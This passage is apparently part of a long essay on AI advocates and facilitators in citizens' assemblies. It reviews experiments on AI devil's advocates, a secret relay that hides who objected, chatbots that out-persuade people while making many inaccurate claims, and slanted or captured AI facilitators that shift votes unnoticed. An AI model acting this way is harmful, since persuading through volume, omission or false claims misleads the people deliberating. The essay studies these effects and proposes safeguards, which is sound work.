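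Concealing who raised an objection has a serious drawback. Nemeth's experiments suggest that an objection has more effect when listeners believe that someone sincerely holds it. The junior's objection was sincere, but the relay made it look like the routine output of a devil's advocate. This deprived the seniors of evidence they should have had, that a colleague really disagreed, and of the chance to ask her what would change her mind.

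The relay would be hard to keep secret outside a laboratory because, as Lee and colleagues accept, users of a real system would normally know what it can do. Once the seniors know about it, they may suspect the junior whenever the AI objects, and could blame her for arguments the AI came up with itself. Members of a public assembly who discovered such an arrangement afterwards would have reason to distrust everything the AI had told them.

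Lee and colleagues advise designers not to obscure who is speaking unless tests in the intended setting show that it helps. They still think the relay could be useful in closed organisations that punish dissent severely. They also suggest letting the sender see, edit and approve the AI's wording and choose when it appears.

A more open option is for the organiser to tell everyone at the bus table that any of the eight members may send the AI a private comment, which it will introduce as a member's view. The woman whose mother has no smartphone could then object anonymously, and the others would know that somebody at the table held that view, though they might still guess who. The Habermas Machine is similar in that all its users know it collects private critiques from everyone.

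### A facilitator that also plays devil's advocate

The same AI can act as both facilitator and devil's advocate. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a facilitator that also raised objections when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

The 414 participants formed 138 groups of three, and each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members of a group saw the same four, and each also saw two that the others could not, so the groups had to pool what they knew, as in the experiment on choosing an airline pilot.

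Whenever someone posted a message, a language model scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how much they would help:

- a summary, when the group was discussing many facts at once
- a nudge, when somebody had gone quiet
- a devil's advocate message, when members agreed quickly without looking at alternatives

The AI wrote and sent the highest-scoring response if it scored above 70, and otherwise sent nothing. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately. It had no access to the candidates' attributes, so it could not simply steer people to the right answer.

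Without an AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) unanimously chose the best candidate. With the shared AI, 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) did, and the private AI produced the same result. Groups with the shared AI also revealed more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member had known, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. Participants rated the shared AI more highly than the private one, and some disliked the idea that the private AI was telling each person something different.

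Nearly every participant saw a summary and most saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't show how much the objections contributed. The improvement might have come mostly from the summaries.

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and members earned a bonus for doing so. Groups with an AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may come from groups where two members already had the right answer and the third came to agree. That is welcome when the third member is mistaken about a fact, but at the bus table, the person who changes her mind may be the only one who has noticed how the plan would affect her mother.

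### Why a similar facilitator did not improve decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same type, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. The groups had to choose a city to host a sporting event. Some had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had an AI facilitator that posted every 90 seconds.

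The AI got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the members who would have contributed least. Neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly improved the decisions.

Several differences could explain why Córdova and colleagues got a better result. Their AI challenged early agreement, while the one in the city experiment only made sure that everyone spoke and kept a list of pros and cons. Their AI also ran on a newer model and posted when a message seemed useful, not on a schedule. But their task was also easier, because the members of the hiring groups did not all lean towards the same wrong candidate, whereas in the city experiment every member's own information favoured the same wrong city. Disagreement at the start had helped groups choose the right pilot, and it may have helped the hiring groups too.

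Earlier work on AI devil's advocates also used tasks with a right answer. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested one in groups predicting risks. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that their AI led groups to examine the information more carefully and, under the right conditions, make better decisions. It adds that people often struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and that constantly playing the opponent can strain their relationships with colleagues, neither of which is a problem for an AI.

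Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help with questions that have no correct answer, such as how much a county should spend on people who don't drive.

### Facilitators that shift the result

Experiments on questions of value show that a facilitator that takes no side can still affect the outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide money between charities after five minutes of online chat. The groups' answers determined how the researchers gave away $7,200.

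In the larger of two experiments, 225 groups each had one round without an AI, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that asked questions when it detected problems such as hasty agreement. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise.

The groups' decisions did change. The share going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning AI than without an AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but chance is an unlikely explanation for shifts of that size in so many groups. Based on the transcripts, they suspect that the AI made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. If one member of the bus table suggested ending Sunday service, an accurate summary could make the idea sound like one of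 the main options.

Participants preferred the rounds with an AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But they did not contribute more equally than before, and they wrote slightly fewer messages. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in live tests, where AI facilitation rarely improves consensus but remains popular.

In the Dutch study, Xia and colleagues compared their persona AI with a facilitator, which may itself influence a group. They would need to include groups with no AI to determine which of the two influenced the students.

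### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Role of the AI | Task | Sample | Outcome | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Changing personas, compared with a facilitator | Discuss two Dutch climate policies | 16 students in 4 groups | Less movement towards the group's initial side with personas; more common ground with the facilitator | No groups without an AI; no joint decision |
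| Lee and colleagues, counterarguments | Devil's advocate | Choose an employee and a contractor | 48 people in 12 groups | Higher satisfaction | Only 12 juniors; role-played opinions |
| Lee and colleagues, relay | Devil's advocate that also secretly relays one member's objections | The same | 48 people in 12 groups | Juniors felt less safe and less influential | Only 12 juniors; seniors did not know about the relay |
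| Córdova and colleagues | Facilitator that sometimes plays devil's advocate | Find the best job candidate | 414 people in 138 groups | Unanimous correct choices rose from 32.6% to 56.5% | Effect of the objections unknown; task had a right answer |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Facilitator | Find the best host city | 1,475 people in 281 groups | More information shared; decisions no better | Task had a right answer; human facilitators untrained |
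| Parisi and colleagues | Facilitator | Divide donations between charities | 879 people in 293 groups | No significant gain in agreement; some allocations shifted | Five-minute chats; agreement already high |

### What remains untested in a real assembly

None of these experiments took place in a citizens' assembly, and none included an AI that argued for one constituency throughout. The personas in the Dutch experiment kept changing, and the Korean devil's advocate opposed whatever the majority favoured. Some seniors took it less seriously because they noticed that its position shifted with the group's. An advocate for non-drivers would be consistent, which might make it more credible or make members tire of it sooner.

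The experiments also leave out most of what surrounds a discussion in an assembly. Participants typed to strangers for five to 20 minutes at a time. They did not hear witnesses, read a balanced information pack or sit with a trained facilitator, any of which might already supply the arguments that an AI would add. None of the experiments compared the AI with a person from the missing group. Lee and colleagues mention that they could have added a second human junior instead of an AI, which would have shown whether the AI was a good substitute for a human ally.

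The most important gap is that none of the researchers asked absent people, whom an advocate is supposed to help, whether the group's decision had become any fairer to them. The researchers measured opinions, satisfaction, shared information and correct choices instead. A test in the bus assembly could ask non-drivers to compare recommendations from tables with and without an advocate, without telling them which were which.

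One assembly would be too small to settle the matter. If every table tries two arrangements, the number of tables needed is roughly

(2.8 / d)²,

where d is the average difference between the arrangements divided by the standard deviation of that difference across tables. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Parisi and colleagues used a stricter version of the formula to plan their experiments, and treated a d of 0.35 as a moderate effect. Detecting that would take 64 tables, while an assembly of 100 people has about 12. Organisers would have to run the same trial in six such assemblies and pool the results. By the same formula, the four Dutch groups could reliably have revealed only a d of 1.4 or more, four times as large.

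Simulating the members with language models would be cheaper, and researchers often do this when they can't run live trials. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* cites evidence that groups of AI agents behave differently from groups of people and fail to capture how conflicts develop. A simulated group of drivers might accept a good argument about smartphones far more readily than eight real people would.

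## Undue influence on the assembly's members

An organiser who brings in an AI advocate for non-drivers presumably wants it to change some minds. Suppose three drivers in the bus assembly turn against the minibuses after a morning with the advocate. They may have learned that people without smartphones could not book a seat, in which case the advocate did its job. But the advocate may also have raised objections faster than the drivers could think about them. That would be undue influence, which comes from volume, technique or status rather than the merit of the reasons.

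### Three tests of an advocate's success

An organiser can't tell from the number of members who changed their minds whether an AI advocate had undue influence. It helps to ask whether members heard the best reply to the advocate's case, whether its claims were true, and whether its influence came from its reasons or from its capacity to argue.

To look for missing replies, the organiser could give the transcript to someone who favours the minibuses and ask which points they would have answered. If the county plans a telephone booking line and nobody mentioned it, the assembly accepted the smartphone objection without hearing the reply to it.

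Checking an argument for truth includes checking for omissions. The psychologist David Rand, who worked on several of the experiments below, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". An advocate might correctly report how many older non-drivers have no smartphone but leave out that most of them have a relative who could book for them.

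The organiser can test whether the AI's reasons or its persuasive skill changed members' minds by having one table talk to the AI while another reads the same points on paper. If views shift much more at the AI's table, something besides the listed points contributed. Some of the extra shift may be legitimate, because the AI can answer members' doubts. The organiser could also have the same AI argue for the minibuses at a third table. If it is equally persuasive there, its skill probably matters more than the reasons it gives.

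*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a different standard, comparing how an AI shifts opinions with how Deliberative Polls shifted them on the same questions. The reasoning is that people can accept a process as fair without agreeing on what it should conclude. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with one of six AI models that were not instructed to persuade them. Average opinions tended to move in the same directions as in the polls. This is reassuring, but the paper acknowledges that an AI can produce the same changes in opinion by different means.

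### How far AI moves opinions in private chats

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Each conversation was with one of 19 language models, covered one of 707 political issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. The typical set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation. With every persuasive technique combined, the estimate rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. For one of the models, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

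Opinions are harder to shift in elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a candidate. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, support rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that lasted a month. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters*. The effect also reached double figures on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A county's bus routes probably have more in common with that measure than with a choice between Trump and Harris, since few people have settled opinions about bus routes or psychedelic drug policy.

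Newer models are at least as persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Chatbots raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and a human campaigner's video raised it by 13.5. The comparison favours the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most.

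A fairer contest came from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The AI still won. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, using the AI that had beaten them, and also tested an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a person:

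| Speaker | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

At human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write, which is the kind of capacity the third test is meant to detect.

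### More claims, and fewer of them true

In the 2025 experiments, an AI told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to persuade. Each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry, added less than half a point. But Chen, Kalla and Le found that telling OpenAI's models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them less persuasive.

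The AI's claims were less reliable when it offered more facts, which members would otherwise have reason to welcome. Across all the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the AI's claims as accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of techniques produced 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

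The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that an organiser could insist on accuracy without making the advocate useless.

Members are unlikely to catch the errors themselves. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones.

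One side's advocate may also make more errors than the other's. Vargiu and Nai report that in Lin's experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all were told to stay factual. Something similar could happen with buses if a model's training data included much about cities but very little about rural counties. Its advocate for non-drivers would then have to guess more often than an advocate for the county's finances.

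### From a private chat to a table of eight

All these people talked to the AI alone, usually by typing. In the later of the two experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, the typical participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 757. At an assembly table, seven other people also want to speak, and a 294-word message would take about two minutes to read aloud. Someone at the table may also know that a claim about the 14 bus is wrong and correct it in front of everyone. The experiments also involved strangers, whereas assembly members get to know and perhaps trust each other over several weekends.

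For these reasons, an AI advocate would probably sway people less in a facilitated group than it sways a person alone, though nobody has tested this. But the effect could be larger in some groups, because a member convinced by the AI can repeat its arguments with a sincerity the AI lacks.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank after group discussion in the Deliberative Polls that Hewitt and colleagues used as a benchmark, but it did not shrink after private conversations with the AI.

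The number of AIs at the table may matter too. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* describes a game in which people and AI agents had to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. When one participant in eight was an AI, the group reached agreement more easily and on largely human terms. When a third were AIs, they supplied about 61 per cent of the words in the final descriptions. AIs told to stick to their own descriptions made agreement harder but had more influence on the ideas behind it. Describing a shape is different from debating bus policy, but an advocate is also supposed to stick to its position. If an organiser gave non-drivers, shopkeepers and taxpayers one advocate each, the share of AIs at the table would soon approach a third.

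An organiser could, without noticing, remove the protection that the group gives its members. If each member can consult the advocate privately on a tablet, the set-up is close to the one in the persuasion experiments, and the effects may be similar.

### Counting the arguments

Here is an invented example. In its first two days, the bus assembly hears 12 arguments for the minibuses and 4 against. The organiser then brings in an advocate for non-drivers:

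| | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advocate speaks | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| The advocate adds 6 | 12 | 10 | 45% |
| The advocate adds 20 | 12 | 24 | 67% |

Adding 6 arguments corrects a lopsided discussion. Adding 20 makes it lopsided the other way, and does so without anyone finding a better reason.

A count can mislead. One argument about hospital appointments may outweigh ten about the colour of the buses, so 12 to 4 could fairly reflect the evidence. The organiser therefore needs something to compare the count with. If, before the assembly began, the advisory group had listed the distinct arguments worth hearing and found 12 for and 10 against, the first 6 additions would close the gap between 4 and 10. The other 14 would have to be new discoveries, trivial points or restatements of the smartphone objection, and somebody could check which they were.

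### When five votes decide

A small effect can decide the result. In another invented example, 82 members of a 100-person assembly support a recommendation that needs 80 per cent. After a last session with an advocate, support falls to 77 per cent and the recommendation fails. A net loss of three votes would have been enough to defeat it.

The threshold favours whoever argues against a proposal. An opponent needs to win over only 3 of the 82 supporters, while a supporter needs a four-to-one majority. In the bus assembly, if all six non-drivers object to a plan, an advocate can block it by persuading just three drivers. This could be valuable protection for a minority, but it also lets an advocate decide the outcome while barely changing average opinion.

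The point scores from the experiments don't translate directly into votes. A member whose support drops from 90 to 80 out of 100 still votes in favour, and only members who were nearly undecided are likely to switch. An organiser who wants to know how the advocate affected the vote should therefore hold a trial vote before it speaks and another afterwards, and ask those who switched why. If several of them mention a claim that turns out to be false, the assembly has a good reason to vote again.

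When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 attitude experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if an assembly votes on the afternoon of the conversation, its recommendation will remain after the effect has faded. Leaving a few weeks between the advocate's last contribution and the vote would let some of the effect wear off. Members may also forget good reasons in that time, so they should have the arguments and replies in writing.

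### Equal time and a limit on arguments

Equal time is the simplest remedy, and assemblies are already familiar with it. The 2026 experiments support it, since an AI limited to human length and speed lost its lead over the best debaters. But the limit has to cover the amount of material as well as the minutes, because an AI could make 12 claims in the time a nervous charity director takes to make three.

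An AI that is only as persuasive as elite debaters can still have an unfair advantage over ordinary assembly members. In these experiments, untrained members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, while the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI each moved it by nearly 10. The woman whose mother has no smartphone would therefore be at a disadvantage even if the AI were slowed down.

Limiting the number of arguments deals with volume more directly. The organiser might allow the advocate six, each new to the discussion. The advocate would then have to pick its strongest points, and members would have time to answer each one. Deciding what counts as one argument is hard, because "the app excludes older people, disabled people and anyone without a data plan" could be one or three. A person has to decide, preferably one who doesn't care which plan wins. Arguments over the limit can go into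 a written annex so that true and relevant points aren't lost.

### Opposing advocates and false balance

Neither remedy guarantees that members hear a good reply, but an opposing advocate might. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 after questioning either two AIs that argued opposite sides or one AI that argued a randomly chosen side. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two AIs and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one.

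That small average change combines large changes in opposite directions. When people started with the right answer and a lone AI argued for the wrong one, only 49.3 per cent still had the right answer at the end. When they started with the wrong answer and the lone AI argued for the right one, 74.7 per cent switched to it. Whether a lone advocate is very useful or very harmful therefore depends on whether it is right, which listeners can't easily tell.

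*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer models and little-known scientific topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but a lone advocate did not raise it. Both studies used claims that were either true or false, so the results may not apply to questions of value.

Pairing AI advocates for opposing positions can create false balance, making experts seem more evenly divided than they are. Suppose nine of the ten transport planners the county consulted expect the minibuses to save money. If one AI argues each position for ten minutes, members may come away thinking that planners are evenly split. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed all participants how many experts were on each side,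 and showed some of them a comment from one expert on each side as well. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between different levels of expert agreement, despite having seen the count. Printing "nine out of ten" in the reading pack may therefore not be enough to prevent false balance.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, studied two possible remedies for false balance in public discussions about vaccination: inviting more speakers from the side with more evidence, and warning the audience about false balance beforehand. An assembly can also keep advocates away from questions of fact on which experts largely agree. The planners can present the likely saving and its uncertainty, and the advocates can then argue about whether the saving is worth what passengers would lose, a question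 on which nobody can say that one side should get nine-tenths of the time.

The two AIs must also really oppose each other. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment, summed up by its title, in which a second AI joined a persuasive conversation. If one advocate politely gives way in front of the members, they may think the argument is over. An advocate should concede a factual error, but the organiser should remind members that an AI's concession doesn't settle the question.

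### Checked sources and disclosure

The advisory group that vets the reading pack could also vet the advocate's sources, and the organiser could restrict the advocate to claims it can trace to those sources. Checking claims afterwards is much harder. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 factual claims per conversation, so a person who needed five minutes for each would take about three hours to check a single chat. Vetted sources reduce false claims, but an advocate can still leave out whatever hurts its case, which an opponent is better placed to notice.

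Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but its value depends on what the organiser discloses. Telling people that the speaker is an AI does very little to reduce its influence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans short policy messages written by an AI. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, whether it named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

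Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a fuller disclosure on 1,500 British adults who chatted with a persuasive AI. Opinion shifted by 12.6 points without a label identifying the chatbot as an AI and by 13.1 with a prominent one. A third group also saw the AI's instructions, including the position it would argue for, and shifted by only 6.3. Nearly everyone had recognised the chatbot as an AI anyway, so they learned something new from seeing its purpose but not from the label.

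Revealing the AI's instructions might help an assembly less than it helped participants in that experiment. Those instructions told the AI to hide its goal, which would put people on guard, while an honest advocate's instructions would contain nothing so alarming. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some of their minds.

Suspicion can also make people discount good arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect for a chatbot that argued for economists' consensus against popular misconceptions. Members who learn that an AI speaks for non-drivers may listen less to everything it says, including true points that nobody else has mentioned. Disclosure therefore weakens an advocate without making its influence depend more on its reasons. The organiser should still disclose the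 advocate's purpose, because members have a right to know it, but should not treat disclosure as a substitute for a reply.

### The facilitator's less visible influence

None of these remedies works as well on a facilitator, because it has no declared side that it could disclose or others could answer. It influences members through the questions it asks, how it words a summary and which option it lists first. "How could we make the minibuses work for everyone?" and "Should the county keep its fixed routes?" are both fair questions, but the first treats the choice of minibuses as already made.

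An AI can shift people's opinions without being instructed to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with an AI that had no such instruction shifted opinions in a direction that depended on the AI's stance. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, the two AI facilitators shifted how groups divided the money, although neither favoured a cause.

The chatbot in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* was instructed not to steer participants. Before their group met, people who talked to it shifted their views by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 for people without it. Their views then shifted less during the discussion. They may have thought harder, or the AI may have nudged them, and the researchers leave both possibilities open. Either way, more of the change happened in private, where no other member could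 reply.

The three tests still apply to a facilitator, but they are harder to carry out. A facilitator's summary can leave out the smartphone objection without saying anything false. There is no opponent to supply the best reply. An auditor can count an advocate's 20 arguments in the transcript, but one slanted sentence in a summary is hard to spot because it looks like any other.

A facilitator's influence may be weaker than an advocate's at any one table, though no experiment has compared their influence. It can still add up across tables. Five human facilitators will probably have different biases that partly cancel out across the bus assembly, but five copies of one AI are likely to share the same bias. If three drivers' votes decide the outcome, a slight push at every table could be enough to change it. The organiser can test for this by varying the order of the options and the wording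 of the questions between tables, then checking whether the votes vary with them.

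## Capture of the advocate by those who set it up

A slight push at every table may be an accident of the AI's training, or somebody may have intended it. A role is captured when it comes under the control of an interest other than the one it should serve. AI advocates are easy to capture because other people decide which constituencies get one, who belongs to each, what goes into the brief, which sources the AI may use, which company supplies the model and when the AI speaks. An AI will also usually deliver a speech that a sponsor has rewritten, which a charity director could refuse to do.

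### Owners, tenants and nobody else

Suppose a town council asks an assembly what to do about housing, and the organiser provides one AI advocate for owners and one for tenants. Nobody speaks for the people who would live in the town if it had more homes, such as a nurse who commutes from 30 miles away.

The assembly has time for three topics. To choose them, the organiser asks each advocate to score four possible topics from 0 to 10 by how much they matter to its constituency. The table also gives the scores that an advocate for future residents might have added:

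| Topic | Owners | Tenants | Total for two | Future residents | Total for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to existing homes | 6 | 9 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Parking and traffic | 9 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Rent rises | 4 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| How many homes to build | 5 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 21 |

With two advocates, the question of how many homes to build ranks last and drops off the agenda, so the members spend their weekends on repairs, parking and rent, even if both advocates score the topics honestly. Adding a third advocate moves the question to first place, and parking drops off instead.

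A council that wanted to avoid a fight over building could get this result without editing a brief. Councillors depend on current voters, and most future residents can't vote in the town. Members might not notice the gap, because "owners and tenants" sounds like it covers everybody. The organiser could limit the problem by publishing the constituencies it rejected and its reasons, much as Mary Laffoy explained her choice of speakers to the Irish parliament. Members could also have the right to add a constituency or a topic after the first weekend.

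The definition of each constituency also matters. "Owners" could mean people who own the home they live in, or anyone who owns property in the town, including landlords who live elsewhere. A landlords' association would have good reason to press for the wider definition, because the owners' advocate would then represent its members too. Assembly members would probably not notice unless the organiser told them the definition and how many people of each kind it covered.

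### How sponsors shape human forums

Sponsors of forums without AI have similar opportunities. Boeker and Elstub write in *The Possibility of Critical Mini-Publics* that organisers of small forums of ordinary citizens, including citizens' assemblies, usually choose the experts and control the agenda and timing, which can let them steer the result. The authorities can then pick the recommendations they like.

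Boeker and Elstub think only a few forums are outright manipulative. Critics alleged that the organisers of one Italian forum used it to distract attention from demands that citizens' groups had already made, while keeping those groups out. But even well-intentioned organisers can restrict what a forum considers. The terms of reference for British Columbia's widely praised assembly on electoral reform ruled out one of the options its members preferred.

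The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a broader criticism in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a companion to a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han. They argue that many people who want to combine AI with democracy imagine a democracy without politics, meaning without struggles over power and resources. Farrell's example is OpenAI's call for democratic ways to set rules for AI. The company asked how AI should represent disputed views, but not who decides when to release a new model or who gets the money, and the results would not bind it.

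Farrell also draws on an old comparison between a representative body and a map, whose makers have to decide which features to include. The housing organiser's map shows whether people own or rent, but not whether they have managed to move to the town. That choice still affects the assembly even if it follows fair rules from its first session.

Farrell's criticism suggests that organisers should ask who gains from how a forum is set up, even when everyone involved means well. I would not conclude from it that assemblies are a sham, and Farrell himself warns against general cynicism.

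### The brief, the sources and the timetable

A single sentence in an AI's instructions can bias it, as Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They audited a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts to readers. They gave Grok X's published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and used another AI to classify the 1,170 claims Grok produced. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it.

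The researchers repeated the test, leaving out each of X's four guidelines in turn. The slant depended mainly on one guideline, which told Grok to be truthful and to challenge "mainstream narratives" but didn't mention abortion. When they left it out, they found no significant bias.

A housing brief could contain a similar sentence, such as "Concentrate on practical solutions." This sounds harmless, but it might lead the tenants' advocate to ask for a faster complaints procedure and never mention limits on rent. Either the council or the firm that sets up the software could insert it. Members might not see the problem even if they read the brief. To find it, someone would have to run the advocate with and without each line, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did.

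The choice of sources can bias an advocate that never says anything false. If an AI advocate for tenants may use only council statistics, and the council doesn't count tenants who move out because they are afraid to complain, the AI has no evidence about them. Assembly members can't easily notice that this evidence is missing. The organiser could let tenants and their opponents nominate sources, and publish a list of the sources it rejected, with its reasons.

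Whoever controls the timetable can weaken even a good advocate by letting it speak only after the tables have drafted their recommendations. Members might not realise that someone had chosen this order. Publishing the timetable would help, as would a rule that any table can call on any advocate. If an AI facilitator decides when the advocates speak, anyone who captures the facilitator also gains some control over the advocates.

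### One supplier behind every role

The supplier influences an advocate before anyone writes a brief. Many tests place AI models somewhat left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right on average, but the lean was not statistically significant. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real ones and also found left-leaning or centrist tendencies, along with a bias against right-conservative parties.

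But a model's political lean depends on how people use it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide American voters. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format also affected the measured lean.

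Writing summaries is closer to a facilitator's job than answering a questionnaire is. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports, then compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini leaned right compared with the other models, and GPT leaned slightly left.

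An organiser therefore can't look up a model's politics and correct for them. It is also unclear what a left-wing lean would mean for housing, since people on the left disagree about how much to build. The organiser would do better to test the model on the assembly's own question, with the same brief it will use in the assembly.

If one model plays every role, a single mistake can affect the whole discussion. Suppose the model has the planning rules wrong and treats three storeys as the legal limit, when the real limit is five. The owners' advocate objects to three-storey flats, the tenants' advocate demands them, and the facilitator accurately summarises the disagreement. Nobody mentions five storeys. If three models each had an independent 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, all three would make it only 0.1 per cent of the time:

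0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If one model argues both sides and facilitates, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. Using a single supplier also gives anyone who can put pressure on that company a way to influence all three roles.

### A captured advocate and a captured facilitator

When a captured advocate exaggerates, its opponents have good reason to correct it, and members already know which side it is on. These safeguards fail if the advocate argues its side too weakly. Suppose landlords have influenced the tenants' brief, and the AI argues only for a better complaints form and concedes everything else. The landlords' advocate won't object, and members may conclude that tenants have little to complain about. Only tenants are likely to correct that impression.

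A captured facilitator is harder to spot because members don't expect it to have a side. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans chat with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now an old model. Participants didn't know which version they had. Only 54 per cent of those with a biased version recognised the bias, and recognising it did not measurably reduce its influence, though the sample may have been too small to show a reduction.

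On multifamily housing and another little-known policy that liberals tend to support, both Democrats and Republicans were less supportive after talking to the conservative version than after talking to the neutral one. The neutral version itself moved members of both parties in a liberal direction.

In a second task, dividing a city budget, the three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different aspects of the choice. A captured facilitator could also stress some aspects of a choice over others.

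Members may even trust a facilitator more while it is shifting their decisions. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, participants reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI shifted the allocations, so an organiser who measured only trust would have seen no problem. Nobody had captured these facilitators, and a sponsor who wanted a particular result could presumably cause a larger shift.

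A small slant can also grow if members keep responding to each other through the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a social network in which an AI rewrites what people say before others read it. At each step, a person's opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight λ, and the rewritten views of others. The AI moves each view a fraction p of the way towards a position that it treats as neutral. If everyone has the same λ, and everyone's total influence on others is equal, the average opinion eventually shifts by

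(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × p) × the effect of rewriting everyone's original view once.

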